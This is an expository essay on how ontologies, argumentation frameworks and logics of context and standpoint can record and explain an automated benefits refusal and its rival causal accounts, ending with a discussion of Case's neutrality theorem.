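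Katie Atkinson's version of the argument adds the current circumstances and a value that the goal promotes. In Mara's case, it might run: her employment record is missing, so the office should ask her for it, to get a complete file, which promotes accuracy. Atkinson lists sixteen critical questions that somebody could use to challenge such an argument. Four of them are:

| Critical question | A possible objection in Mara's case |
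|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as believed? | The record arrived on 1 March and a clerk misfiled it |
| Is there another way to reach the goal? | The office can get the record from her employer |
| Does the action have a side effect that harms another value? | She will fall behind with her rent while she waits |
| Does it rule out another action that promotes another value? | The office can't pay her provisionally while a request is open |

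Bench-Capon and Prakken turn part of this scheme into two rules that a program could execute:

a ∧ r ⇒ p, Dp, r ⇝ Da

a ∧ r ⇒ ¬p, Dp, r ⇝ ¬Da

D means "the agent desires", ⇒ means "normally leads to", and ⇝ marks a tentative step. Suppose r stands for "the record is missing", a for "the office asks for it", and p for "the file is complete". The record is missing, asking for it normally leads to a complete file, and the office wants a complete file, so the first rule gives a reason to ask. If p instead stands for "the office decides the claim within thirty days", and today is day thirty, the second rule gives a reason not to ask. The program gathers the reasons on each side and compares the values that each action promotes and demotes. If two ways of reaching the goal remain defensible, someone has to choose between them outside the logic.

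The two arrows distinguish knowledge about a subject from a pattern of inference. "Asking for a missing record normally leads to a complete file" is knowledge about benefits offices. The step from a goal to an action that achieves it is a pattern of inference, and it would be the same in a hospital. An ontology usually contains only the knowledge about the subject, while the pattern is in the reasoner's code, where Mara's lawyer is unlikely to look.

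People who accept the same premises can still disagree about what to do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, give each argument a value and let each audience rank the values. An attack fails for an audience that ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Suppose the argument "ask for the record" promotes accuracy, the argument "refuse now" promotes speed, and each attacks the other. A caseworker who ranks accuracy first should accept the first argument, and a manager who ranks speed first should accept the second.

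Now suppose somebody points out that a fire destroyed the only copy of the record, so asking for it is pointless. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign factual arguments the value "truth" and require every audience to rank truth highest, which prevents wishful thinking. The argument for asking therefore fails for every audience. It was the only argument attacking "Refuse now", so both the caseworker and the manager should accept "Refuse now" until somebody proposes another option, such as paying Mara provisionally.

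An argument scheme can also be useful without a program to execute it. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) describes how courts decide American trade-secret cases. In one example, a company cites a precedent in which another company's security measures led the court to find that it had protected its secret. The opponent replies that the company in the new case, unlike the one in the precedent, disclosed the information to outsiders. The company answers that it restricted those disclosures. The scheme identifies the available objections and replies, but the court decides whether the restrictions were enough. If Mara's office stored its arguments this way, a program could list the unanswered critical questions about refusal-17.

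### The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents an OWL ontology that describes an agent's reasoning. The ontology follows a theory the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. A belief is what an agent takes to be true, a desire is what it would like to bring about, and an intention is a commitment to act.

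The ontology has 22 classes and 71 relations between individuals. Beliefs, desires and intentions are mental states, which are endurants in DOLCE's sense. Mental processes are perdurants, and they generate, modify or suppress mental states. A belief can motivate a desire and support an intention, which fulfils the desire and specifies a plan. Goals are descriptions rather than mental states, so several agents can share one.

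Zuppiroli and colleagues wrote 18 competency questions, which the ontology must be able to answer. Suppose scorer-4 misread Mara's monthly income of 1,900 as weekly, and somebody records the refusal in the ontology's terms.

| Competency question | Answer from the record |
|---|---|
| Which beliefs motivated desire-17? | Belief-17: Mara earns 1,900 a week |
| Which desire does intention-17 fulfil? | Desire-17: not to pay Mara's claim |
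| Which process generated intention-17? | The scoring at 10:41 |
| Which justifications support intention-17? | Justification-17: her score was below the minimum |

The first answer would help Mara a great deal, because she could see at once that the figure is wrong.

In the ontology, a justification is a description of the reason, evidence or rationale behind a mental state or process, not a minimal set of premises. Each justification is a separate entity of the class Justification, so several people can refer to the same one, such as justification-17, link evidence to it or dispute it.

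Some of the axioms are surprisingly strong. They require every intention to fulfil some desire, and every belief to motivate some desire and support some intention. If somebody records that an agent believes it is Tuesday, a reasoner infers that this belief motivates a desire and supports an intention, but can't identify either. Scorer-4 adds up points and probably has nothing that corresponds to a desire. A modeller who records Scorer-4's intention to refuse Mara's claim must either invent a desire or let the reasoner infer one, so the record would describe reasoning that never happened.

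### Tests with a language model and an agent platform

Zuppiroli and colleagues first tested whether the ontology helps a language model, GPT-4o, reason about an agent's mental states. They started with a dataset of more than 10,000 everyday tasks, labelled with where and when people usually do them, and kept the 47 on which the labellers largely agreed. They then built 13 test cases by hand from those tasks. The model answered each one with and without the ontology in its prompt.

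Nine cases tested whether the model could find inconsistencies. In two of them, adding the ontology helped it find some that it otherwise missed. In the other seven, it reached the same conclusions with or without the ontology. In one of the two, the model flagged checking into a hotel while at home either way, but it flagged buying water filters at work only when it had the ontology. The second probably isn't a contradiction, since people can order water filters from their desks.

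The other four cases tested whether the model could write suitable triples. In one, a banking app reports that somebody called Ghadeh has requested $250. In the model's triples, the message leads to a belief, the belief to a desire to pay, and the desire to an intention. Zuppiroli and colleagues consider the triples plausible, and most are. But in the published triples, the intention to pay also triggers the process that generated it. A query for what triggered the process would return two answers, one of which is the result of the process. The ontology's published axioms don't exclude this loop.

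Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and note that it doesn't separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's design. That seems right. The experiment shows that a model can express reasoning in the ontology's vocabulary, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect. It doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on that reasoning. Researchers test this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

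The second experiment used SEMAS, a platform for agents that run on logical rules. A SEMAS rule has a triggering belief, further conditions, and a list of actions. The agents worked with a knowledge graph of about 100,000 triples on Italian scholars in 2024 and their co-authors. The platform turned triples about leading authors and their collaborations into beliefs. When a leading author had suitable co-authors, rules started a plan to look for advantageous affiliations, and the platform wrote the results back as triples.

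This case study used a preliminary version of the ontology. Zuppiroli and colleagues report no measurements of accuracy or speed, and no comparison with agents that lacked the ontology. The case study shows that a working program can express its beliefs in the ontology's vocabulary. The program reasoned by applying SEMAS rules, and the ontology described the rules' inputs and outputs.

### When the stored reason is not the real one

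Zuppiroli and colleagues argue that storing justifications lets people reconstruct the deliberation behind an agent's mental states. Whether they can depends on how the justifications were recorded. Their published axioms require a Justification to be a description and to justify at least one mental state or process, but they don't require that the agent used it, or even that it existed when the agent acted.

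Suppose again that the fault at 10:42 sent the refusal, and that the letter template automatically creates a Justification with the text "score below the minimum". A program that queries the justifications for the intention to refuse Mara's claim will return this text. The reasoner will find no contradiction, and the text is true, since Mara scored 41. But she got the letter because of the fault, not because of her score. So storing a justification doesn't by itself make an agent explainable.

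A more reliable method is to compute the explanation from a record of what the agent did. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the agent's action log and a tree of its goals and plans. To explain an action, the method collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible or ruled out alternatives, and the available options that the agent passed over. To answer a contrastive question, of the form "why did you do this instead of that?", it leaves out whatever doesn't bear on the contrast. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, one of which is that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts, that the agent had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

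Suppose the office's agent can either refuse a claim, if the score is under 50, or ask for a record, if one is missing. Mara asks why it refused her claim instead of asking for her record. The answer depends on what the agent had in its data:

| The agent's data on 3 March | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Score 41, record missing | The score was under 50, and the agent preferred refusing to asking |
| Score 41, record wrongly marked complete | The score was under 50, and the agent believed that no record was missing |

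In the first case Mara should challenge the office's priorities, and in the second she should correct its data. If the fault sent the letter without involving the agent, the refusal isn't in the agent's log, so the method rules out the agent as its source. Mara's lawyer would then know to look at the mailing system. All this assumes that the log is complete and accurate.

When an agent passes over an available option, the explanation under Winikoff's basic method is that it valued the chosen one more. This is a guess, because a programmer may simply have listed the chosen option, such as "refuse", first. Winikoff notes that adding information about values to the tree would explain these preferences more precisely.

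Past actions are also easier to explain than future ones. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that a program can explain an agent's past behaviour from stored information about the agent's decisions. To explain why the agent won't do something in future, the program has to run the agent's reasoning without acting on it and find out what stops the agent from choosing the relevant plan. The office would need to do the same to tell Mara what still prevented an award.

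An accurate explanation may not make people trust a system more. Winikoff showed online participants six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none, and analysed 104 responses. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But neither type increased trust significantly compared with no explanation, and in two scenarios people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

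These results are discouraging for designers who hope explanations will increase trust. But trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps someone like Mara. If her explanation showed that scorer-4 had treated 1,900 a month as 1,900 a week, she would have good reason to trust scorer-4 less.

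## Storing rival explanations side by side

Mara's lawyer and the office disagree about why the office refused her claim. Filing-17 is the event in which her claim arrived without an employment record, and scoring-17 is the event in which scorer-4 gave her 41 points. A missing record lowers a claim's score by 25 points, so both sides accept that filing-17 caused scoring-17. They disagree about what happened after scoring-17.

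- The office thinks that the mailing program compared her 41 points with the minimum of 50 and then sent the letter. On this account, scoring-17 caused refusal-17.
- The lawyer thinks that the mailing program refuses every incomplete claim before it looks at the score. On this account, filing-17 caused both scoring-17 and refusal-17, and scoring-17 did not cause refusal-17.

Without that last denial, the two accounts would be compatible. If filing-17 caused scoring-17 and scoring-17 caused refusal-17, then by axiom 9 filing-17 also caused refusal-17. The denial also matters in practice, because a minimum score of 40 would have got Mara her benefit if the office is right, but not if the lawyer is.

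Each account is an explanatory framework, a consistent set of causal or normative claims that someone uses to interpret shared facts. Keeping both accounts in one system is difficult.

### How one contradiction spoils a store

If the office stores both "scoring-17, causes, refusal-17" and its denial, the store has no models. No model can then make the store true and another sentence false, so the store entails every sentence, including that the office owes Mara ten years' rent and that it owes her nothing.

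In practice, a reasoner usually reports the contradiction and stops, so it can't answer even undisputed questions, such as whether refusal-17 is a decision.

The office could avoid this by storing less. *Neutral Substrates* (Case, 2026) works through an automated refusal much like Mara's and describes two ways such a record can go wrong. It can leave out the disputed claims, so that nobody can examine them later, or it can state one side's claim as a fact, so that readers can't see it was somebody's claim.

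### Recording who says what

Attribution means recording that a source asserts a claim without asserting the claim itself. Case writes this as Asserts(x, φ), where x is the source and φ is the claim. For Mara's refusal, the record would contain:

Asserts(office, causes(scoring-17, refusal-17))

Asserts(lawyer, ¬causes(scoring-17, refusal-17))

These statements don't contradict each other, just as a newspaper doesn't contradict itself by quoting two politicians who disagree. In Case's example, the record presents as fact that a decision took place at a certain time, used a particular scoring model and cited a particular policy. It attributes to a source the claims that the score caused the decision and that the policy justified it. A database field's name doesn't settle whether its contents are presented as fact or attributed to a source. A field called "reason" causes problems if readers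 mistake the office's stated reason for the actual one.

W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the coming version of the standard for graphs of triples, supports attribution by letting one triple appear inside another without being asserted. A node called a reifier stands for the claim. The office's claim becomes "claim-1, reifies, (scoring-17, causes, refusal-17)" and "claim-1, made by, office". W3C deliberately keeps the meaning of "reifies" loose, so a reifier may stand for a statement, a belief, or even an event that made the proposition true. A triple also cannot express "not", so the simplest way to store the lawyer's view is to add a second node, denial-1, and a class that marks it as a denial. A query that ignored this class would list the lawyer as a supporter of the office's account.

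An account usually contains many claims, and a named graph can hold them all under one name. *Named Graphs, Provenance and Trust* (Carroll, Bizer and colleagues, 2005) proposes that publishers attach a "warrant" to a graph, recording whether they assert its contents or only quote them. A publisher can sign the warrant digitally, so the office could check that the lawyer's account came from the lawyer. Readers choose which graphs to accept and their software merges those, so accepting both accounts brings back the contradiction.

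Carroll and colleagues leave such conflicts to the developers of each application. They sketch a simple program that accepts any graph somebody has asserted. It doesn't check for consistency, so if the office and the lawyer each asserted their own graph, it would accept both.

Putting triples in a named graph also doesn't determine what they mean. The W3C working group on RDF 1.1 debated this for a year and a half but didn't standardize an answer, because people were already using named graphs in incompatible ways. Mara's record would mean very different things under three of the interpretations the group considered.

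| Reading | What happens to the two accounts |
|---|---|
| All graphs are true together | The whole store is contradictory |
| Each graph is a quotation | The accounts coexist, but nothing new follows from either |
| Each graph is a separate context | The accounts coexist, and a reasoner can draw conclusions within each |

The working group noted that some existing databases combined all their graphs before reasoning. An office with such a database could store the two accounts in separate graphs and still get a contradiction.

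Case's attributions work like quotations, recording only what someone has asserted. If the office has asserted that filing-17 caused scoring-17 and that scoring-17 caused refusal-17, it doesn't follow that the office has asserted that filing-17 caused refusal-17. This restriction is sensible if the record is evidence of what people said, but Mara's lawyer would also like to know what the office's account commits it to.

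### Reasoning within an account

*Notes on Formalizing Context* (McCarthy, 1993) treats contexts as objects that a logic can describe. The basic formula is ist(c, p), which means proposition p is true in context c. The office's account is one context, in which scoring-17 caused refusal-17, and the lawyer's is another, in which it didn't.

McCarthy considers the formulas that connect contexts the most important ones. McCarthy and Buvac (1997), in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, call them lifting formulas. One for Mara's case might be:

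∀p (ist(case-file, p) → ist(office-account, p))

This formula carries every fact in the case file into the office's account, and a similar one would do the same for the lawyer's. Lifting formulas can also handle differences in terminology, such as when the housing office in the next town calls a letter a "decision". But somebody has to write the formulas, and mistakes can cause serious problems. For example, formulas that carried everything in both accounts back into the case file would make the case file contradictory.

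A truth maintenance system approaches the problem from the assumptions behind each conclusion. de Kleer describes the usual arrangement, in which a problem solver draws inferences and the truth maintenance system records them. de Kleer (1986), in *An assumption-based TMS*, presents a version that can work with inconsistent information. It gives each statement a label, which lists the smallest consistent sets of assumptions from which the statement follows. Take two assumptions:

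- O: the mailing program looks only at scores.
- L: the mailing program refuses incomplete claims before it looks at their scores.

Together with the facts in Mara's file, they produce these labels:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Filing-17 caused scoring-17 | Needs neither assumption |
| Scoring-17 caused refusal-17 | {O} |
| Scoring-17 did not cause refusal-17 | {L} |
| Filing-17 caused refusal-17 | {O}, {L} |

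The system marks the combination of O and L as contradictory and draws no conclusions from it. A program switches from the office's account to the lawyer's by looking for labels satisfied by L instead of O, without repeating any inferences. If the mailing program's code then showed that L was false, the system would remove {L} from every label. It would keep "Filing-17 caused refusal-17", because that also follows from O.

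The labels show which assumptions the dispute depends on, which helps anyone deciding what to investigate. They don't show who believes O or L, so the office would have to record that separately. The labels can also become very long, since twenty assumptions have more than a million possible combinations.

### "According to the office"

Standpoint logic adds two operators to an ordinary logic. □ₛφ means that φ is unequivocally true according to standpoint s, and ◇ₛφ means that φ is possible according to s. *How to Agree to Disagree* (Gómez Álvarez, Rudolph and Strass, 2022) represents a standpoint as a set of "precisifications", each a complete and consistent way to fill in whatever the standpoint leaves open. □ₛφ is true if φ holds in all of them, and ◇ₛφ is true if φ holds in at least one.

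Their main example is a disagreement about forests. A land-cover agency defines a forest as an ecosystem with enough trees. A land-use agency defines it as land that people use for forestry, even if it currently has no trees. Both agencies accept the axiom that nothing is both land and an ecosystem. A modeller who merges their definitions could drop this axiom to avoid a contradiction. But a program could then infer that a forest's land is itself an ecosystem with some further piece of land, which neither agency believes. Standpoint logic keeps the definitions separate and still lets a program find points of agreement. If a forest ecosystem stands on forestry land inside a city, both agencies agree that the city contains a forest, although one means the ecosystem and the other means the land.

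Mara's record has the same structure:

□_office causes(scoring-17, refusal-17)

□_lawyer ¬causes(scoring-17, refusal-17)

□_* causes(filing-17, scoring-17)

The star marks the universal standpoint, which covers whatever holds on every view. Suppose that transitivity is also universal. Then filing-17 caused refusal-17 through the score on the office's account, and without the score on the lawyer's. A reasoner can therefore infer that filing-17 caused refusal-17 on both accounts. This result helps Mara because, if the office must ask for a missing record before it refuses a claim, she can rely on that rule without first winning the argument about the score.

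The conclusion may still be disputed. An auditor might blame the fault at 10:42, and the universal standpoint can include views that nobody has entered. Gómez Álvarez and colleagues show how to state that the named standpoints are the only ones under consideration, but the office would then be making a closed-world assumption about opinions.

Gómez Álvarez and colleagues also translate a version of the logic into the one behind OWL, so that people can use existing reasoners. *Automated reasoning support for Standpoint-OWL 2* (2023) presents a tool that does this. This version attaches standpoints only to whole statements, so it can't express a rule linking two definitions, such as "anything that is forest under the land-use definition is either part of a forest or cleared under the land-cover definition".

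The forest example is about the meaning of a word, and so is the one in *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025), where different organizations define a medical condition by different symptoms. Two doctors with different definitions can both be right by their own standards, but the office and the lawyer can't both be right about what the mailing program did. Standpoint logic represents both kinds of disagreement in the same way, so a reader can't tell from the formulas alone whether one side must be mistaken.

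### Interpretations as objects

An ontology can also represent an interpretation as a separate entity. DOLCE+DnS Ultralite, a lightweight relative of DOLCE, has a pattern for this called descriptions and situations. A description defines roles and types of event, such as "cause" and "effect", so being a cause is a role, like being an applicant. A situation is a group of things that fits the description, such as scoring-17 as the cause and refusal-17 as the effect.

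*F—A Model of Events based on the Foundational Ontology DOLCE+DnS Ultralite* (Scherp, Franz and colleagues, 2009) uses this pattern to build Event-Model-F, an ontology for exchanging information about events. In the paper's scenario, the power fails during a flood. One emergency officer blames a snapped power pole, and another suspects damage at the power plant.

The model's causality pattern links a cause and an effect to a "justification", used here in a different sense to mean the theory behind the causal claim. That theory may be a scientific law or just an opinion. A separate correlation pattern covers events that have a common cause but don't cause each other, which is how the lawyer sees the score and the refusal. An author can use it even when nobody knows the common cause. The interpretation pattern combines these into one view of an event.

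| | Office's interpretation | Lawyer's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Refusal-17 | Refusal-17 |
| Cause | Scoring-17 | Filing-17 |
| Correlated events | None | Scoring-17 and refusal-17 |
| Justification | The program compares scores with the minimum | The program refuses incomplete claims first |

Both interpretations refer to the same refusal-17, so a clerk has to correct its time only once. Scherp and colleagues compared Event-Model-F with eight earlier event models and found that none of those fully supported rival interpretations of one event. Event-Model-F also has a place for the theory behind each causal claim, which a bare "causes" triple lacks. However, they left reasoning over the completed patterns to future work. The model organises the two accounts well, but it offers less help than standpoint logic in working out what each implies.

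### What each method can answer

| Method | Who claims this? | What follows within one account? | What do all accounts share? | Which account fits the evidence better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about statements | Yes | Only with extra axioms | Only claims that every source has made | No |
| Named graphs | Yes, with warrants | Yes, if each graph is a context | Yes, if a program compares the graphs' conclusions | No, though readers can rank sources |
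| McCarthy's contexts | Only if somebody links contexts to people | Yes | Yes, if a program compares the contexts | No |
| Assumption-based truth maintenance | No | Yes | Yes, from the labels | It can only rule out assumptions that contradict the facts |
| Standpoint logic | Yes, if standpoints name people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Event-Model-F | Only if somebody links interpretations to people | Only with further rules | The events and objects they refer to | No |

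Almost nothing in the last column helps readers choose between two consistent accounts. Named graphs come closest to ranking them, because readers can adopt a policy about which sources to trust. Carroll and colleagues mention, for example, a policy of believing whatever at least five independent sources have stated. But five clerks who had all read the same letter could repeat the office's account without knowing anything about the mailing program.

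Standpoint logic can record a choice after someone has made it. *Standpoint Logics with Defeasible Beliefs* (Leisegang, Meyer and Rudolph, 2026) gives the example of a 19th-century American court that had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit, which would have exempted it from import tax, or a vegetable. Botanists call it a fruit, but cooks usually treat it as a vegetable, and the court agreed with the cooks. In the paper's notation, this is L ⪯ C, which means that the legal standpoint inherits everything in the culinary one. If a tribunal agreed with Mara's lawyer, the office could similarly enter "tribunal ⪯ lawyer". Neither formula includes the reasons for the decision, which have to be recorded elsewhere.

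### Testing the accounts

The usual way to choose between causal accounts is to compare their predictions with what happens. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that does this for devices. The program predicts a device's behaviour from the structure and function of its parts, and uses any differences from the observed behaviour to guide its search for faults.

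Past decisions would not show which account is right in Mara's case. Under scorer-4's formula, nobody with an incomplete record can score above 45, so both accounts predict a refusal for every incomplete claim. If the mailing program compares the scores of complete claims in the usual way, the accounts agree about those too. Telling them apart requires an intervention, and the office could do this by running a copy of the mailing program on Mara's file with her score set to 62 and her record still missing. The office's account predicts an award, and the lawyer's predicts a refusal.

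If the copy refuses the claim, the lawyer has strong evidence, but the office may have an answer to it. Argumentation frameworks, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, can help work out which arguments in such an exchange can be accepted. A framework consists of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others.

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A: Mara scored under 50, so her score caused the refusal | B |
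| B: The program refuses incomplete claims first, so her score didn't cause the refusal | A |
| C: With a score of 62 and no record, the program still refused the claim | A |
| D: The office updated the program on 10 March, so a later test doesn't show what it did on 3 March | C |

In the most cautious of Dung's methods, a program accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats these steps with the arguments that remain. With only A and B, it accepts neither. A less cautious method finds each defensible by itself, which does not settle the dispute. Once somebody adds C, the cautious method accepts it, rejects A and therefore accepts B. If the office then adds D, the method accepts D and rejects C, so A and B are deadlocked again. The lawyer now knows to ask for a test on the version of the program that ran on 3 March.

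This is more than any of the storage methods can do, but it depends on what people enter. The basic framework doesn't check whether the update took place or how much it changed, and it treats weak and strong attacks alike. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's ranking of values lets some attacks fail, but it wouldn't help here because C and D are both factual arguments.

Case, whose main result concerns when a shared record can stay neutral, suggests leaving such evaluations to the parties who use the record. The office and the lawyer could then run the same method on the same stored claims and reach different results. For instance, the lawyer might deny that the update affected incomplete claims, and so not accept that D attacks C. The record could store each result as another attributed claim.

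## Whether a shared record can stay neutral about causes and values

The office and Mara's lawyer can work from one record only if the part they share doesn't already settle their dispute. Case calls this shared part a "substrate" and asks when it is neutral between people who may never agree about causes or values. Case answers with a short theorem that depends heavily on one assumption, and has weakened the theorem's claim since publishing it.

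### What "neutral" means

Let S be everything that the shared layer presents as fact, and let F be an explanatory framework, such as the lawyer's account. The sign ⊢ means "entails", ⊬ means "does not entail", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Case counts a framework as admissible if it is internally consistent, has some grounding in evidence and has a documented role in interpreting the record. Admissible frameworks may contradict each other, and they include ones that nobody has thought of when the office designs its database.

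The shared layer has *extension stability* if it is consistent with each admissible framework taken separately:

S ∪ F ⊬ ⊥, for every admissible F

The second condition is about claims that divide the frameworks. A claim p is framework-variant if S entails p when combined with one admissible framework and ¬p when combined with another. *Interpretive non-commitment* requires that, for every such p,

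S ⊬ p and S ⊬ ¬p

A layer that meets both conditions is neutral. Extension stability guarantees interpretive non-commitment. If S entailed that scoring-17 caused refusal-17, adding the lawyer's account would produce a contradiction, so S wouldn't have extension stability. In ordinary logic, interpretive non-commitment also guarantees extension stability, because if S contradicts some framework, the two together entail the denial of everything in S. Case names the conditions separately because they rule out different design mistakes: presenting a disputed claim as fact, and building a layer that some party can't add its own account to.

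### The theorem and its proof

Case allows two kinds of statement in the shared layer. The first is references, which include identifiers, types, times, relations between the things identified, and provenance (where a piece of information came from). Call the set of these S_ref. The second is attributions that the references already determine:

S_ref ⊢ Asserts(x, φ)

For example, a signed and dated letter in Mara's file could determine that her lawyer made a certain claim.

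The theorem assumes what Case calls Referential Common Ground, which is that the references are consistent with every admissible framework:

S_ref ∪ F ⊬ ⊥, for every admissible F

Under this assumption, a layer that contains only the two permitted kinds of statement is neutral. The proof has four steps:

1. Each permitted attribution follows from S_ref, so adding it to S_ref allows no new conclusions.
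2. If S and some framework F together entailed a contradiction, S_ref and F would therefore entail one too.
3. The assumption rules this out for every admissible F, so S has extension stability.
4. Extension stability guarantees interpretive non-commitment, so S is neutral.

The proof is sound, but it adds little to its assumption that the references are consistent with every framework, because the attributions can't change this. The theorem is therefore most useful as a description of what the office has to check.

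The office has to check the references together, because checking them one at a time can miss a conflict between them. Suppose one server's clock puts refusal-17 at 10:42, and another server's log shows that the mailing run ended at 10:40. The office's account, that the mailing run sent the refusal before it ended, is consistent with either time alone but not with both.

Checking frameworks one by one also can't establish that a layer is neutral, however many are compatible with it, because nobody has a list of all the admissible frameworks. A single incompatible framework would show that the layer isn't neutral. Case offers no general procedure for deciding whether a layer is neutral.

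### Mara's refusal in both forms

In Mara's terms, the non-neutral form of Case's example includes two claims that the shared layer presents as fact:

S ⊢ causes(scoring-17, refusal-17)

S ⊢ justifies(policy-7, refusal-17)

The lawyer denies the first, so the lawyer's account contradicts the record. Somebody who accepts the first but thinks that policy-7 conflicts with the housing statute would contradict the second. The neutral form keeps the references and attributes both claims to the office:

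S ⊢ Asserts(office, causes(scoring-17, refusal-17))

S ⊢ Asserts(office, justifies(policy-7, refusal-17))

The lawyer can now deny the first claim without contradicting the record. An auditor could use the same record to ask whether policy-7 applied, and a regulator could check whether the office gave the explanation that disclosure rules require.

By this standard, the small ontology from the start of Mara's case isn't neutral. It contains the triple "refusal-17, applies, policy-7" and an axiom that every decision applies at least one policy. An auditor who thinks a fault caused the letter to be sent without any policy being consulted would disagree with both. Changing "applies" to "cites" fixes the triple, but the axiom would have to move into the office's own framework. People sometimes disagree about types too. The auditor might deny that anyone or anything made a decision at 10:42, which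 would contradict the axiom that every refusal is a decision.

### From an impossibility theorem to a sufficient condition

The first version of Case's paper, *The Ontological Neutrality Theorem*, made a stronger claim. *Neutral Substrate*, a page from Structural Explainability, the project behind the theorem, presents the theorem as an impossibility result: a layer that stays stable under incompatible extensions "must be pre-causal and pre-normative", so it can't contain causal models, values, obligations or policy judgments.

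Mara's case suggests a counterexample to the theorem. The office and the lawyer both accept that filing-17 caused scoring-17, because the missing record lowered her score. If theirs were the only admissible frameworks, a shared layer could present this causal claim as fact and still meet both conditions for neutrality. To exclude such cases, the theorem needs a premise that every causal claim conflicts with some admissible framework.

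The project wrote its proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Structural Explainability's *Neutral Substrate (NS)*, a guide to the code, lists three axioms: `framework_relativity`, `neutral_primitives_undisputed` and `causal_normative_affirmed`. According to the first version's glossary, the idea behind them is that causal and normative claims vary between frameworks, but the existence and identity of things don't. Lean can check that a theorem follows from such axioms, but not whether anybody disputes a particular causal claim or whether everybody accepts a particular reference.

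If the admissible frameworks include future ones, the first version leaves the shared layer empty. Somebody might yet deny any causal claim, and a defender of the first version could exclude causal claims for that reason. But somebody might also yet deny any reference, for example by arguing that Mara never submitted a claim, so the same reason excludes references too.

An intermediate version defended an "if and only if" claim about *neutrality by design*, a guarantee that comes from the structure of the layer. The "only if" half was nearly circular, because Case had defined neutrality by design as a guarantee that comes from the layer containing only the permitted kinds of statement. A layer containing any other kind therefore lacked the guarantee by definition.

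In the current version, Case claims only that the restriction is sufficient for neutrality and leaves the converse as a hypothesis, named `CharacterizationHypothesis` in the Lean code. Case also accepts that the theorem doesn't by itself keep causal or normative claims out of the references, and that the worked example comes with no guarantee at design time. The formalisation establishes that if the references are jointly consistent with every admissible framework and fix all the attributions, then the layer is neutral. It doesn't establish whether any real record meets those conditions. This result is much less striking than the original, but it is true, and it gives the office no reason to delete a causal claim that everybody accepts.

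### When people dispute the references

Suppose the office writes to Mara again on 12 March. The second letter corrects her income but still refuses the claim. Appeals must arrive within thirty days of the decision, and her lawyer appeals on 8 April. The office says the appeal is late because it made its only decision on 3 March and the second letter merely restated it. The lawyer
 says the second letter was a new decision, so the appeal is in time.

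Case accepts that Referential Common Ground fails in disputes like this one. The shared layer contradicts the lawyer if it links both letters to refusal-17, and the office if it records two distinct decisions. Case suggests that a system can instead store such disputed judgments as attributed claims. The shared layer would then refer to two letters, which both sides accept, and attribute to each side its view of how many decisions the letters report. OWL makes this fairly easy because it allows two names to refer to the same thing unless someone states that they refer to different things.

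But after this retreat, a clerk can no longer use the shared layer to find out when the office decided Mara's claim. Another retreat may be needed if Mara says that the second letter never arrived, because the parties may then dispute whether the office sent it.

Case (2026), in *Referential Regimes*, studies rules for when something stays the same through changes to its records. Each rule names what has to stay fixed, and then classifies kinds of change by whether they preserve it. For a policy, one candidate is its content and another is its structure. The two can give opposite answers, and software may use a third rule that nobody chose, such as a version number that goes up with every edit:

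| Change to policy-7 | If content must stay fixed | If structure must stay fixed | By version number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody rearranges its sections but not its requirements | Same policy | New policy | New policy |
| Somebody changes the minimum from 50 to 45, in the same section | New policy | Same policy | New policy |
| Somebody corrects a spelling mistake | Same policy | Same policy | New policy |

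Case used Lean to derive some of these classifications from stated assumptions, but the choice of what must stay fixed still needs a separate justification. An office that wanted to avoid responsibility for old refusals might prefer whichever rule made policy-7 a new policy.

*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) covers the last column. Suppose the office declares that a policy remains the same as long as its content does, but its database identifies policies by version number. On 2 March a clerk corrects a spelling mistake, and the policy gets a new version number. When the lawyer asks for all refusals under the policy that applied to Mara, the search returns only those since 2 March, although the policy has been in force since January. Every record is accurate, and a reasoner finds no contradiction.

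Case's audit looks for pairs of records that count as one thing under the declared rule but as two in the software. The versions before and after the spelling correction are such a pair. The correction didn't change the structure either, so this pair doesn't show that the database uses the structure rule.

The audit covers only the parts of the software that the office discloses or the auditor finds. An audit that passed can also fail later, even if the software and the compared records haven't changed. If the office finds a log showing that one version of a policy is a spelling correction of another, the declared rule will treat the two as the same policy, and the auditor may find a new mismatch. So even a layer with a carefully neutral declaration can depend on a rule of sameness that no party has seen or agreed to.

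### Who decides which frameworks count

Case doesn't claim that the test for admitting frameworks is neutral. Suppose Mara suspects the office of refusing everybody on her street. The office has the logs, so she can't support her suspicion, and it may fail the requirement for evidence. The office has staff to document its own account, which would pass easily.

Each framework the test excludes lets more claims count as neutral, because a shared layer only has to be consistent with the frameworks that pass. If the office rejected the lawyer's account for poor documentation, and no other admissible framework disagreed with the office, the layer could present "scoring-17 caused refusal-17" as fact and still satisfy both of Case's conditions. It would then meet the definition of neutral, but calling it neutral would mislead almost everybody.

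Dropping the requirement for evidence creates the opposite problem. Somebody could consistently maintain that Mara doesn't exist, and then even her identifier couldn't go in the shared layer. Someone has to choose a test between these extremes, and it should probably not be the office whose decisions are in dispute. At a minimum, the record could list the frameworks that failed the test and the reasons given for rejecting them, so that a tribunal can see which frameworks its neutrality doesn't cover.

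### A field called "reason"

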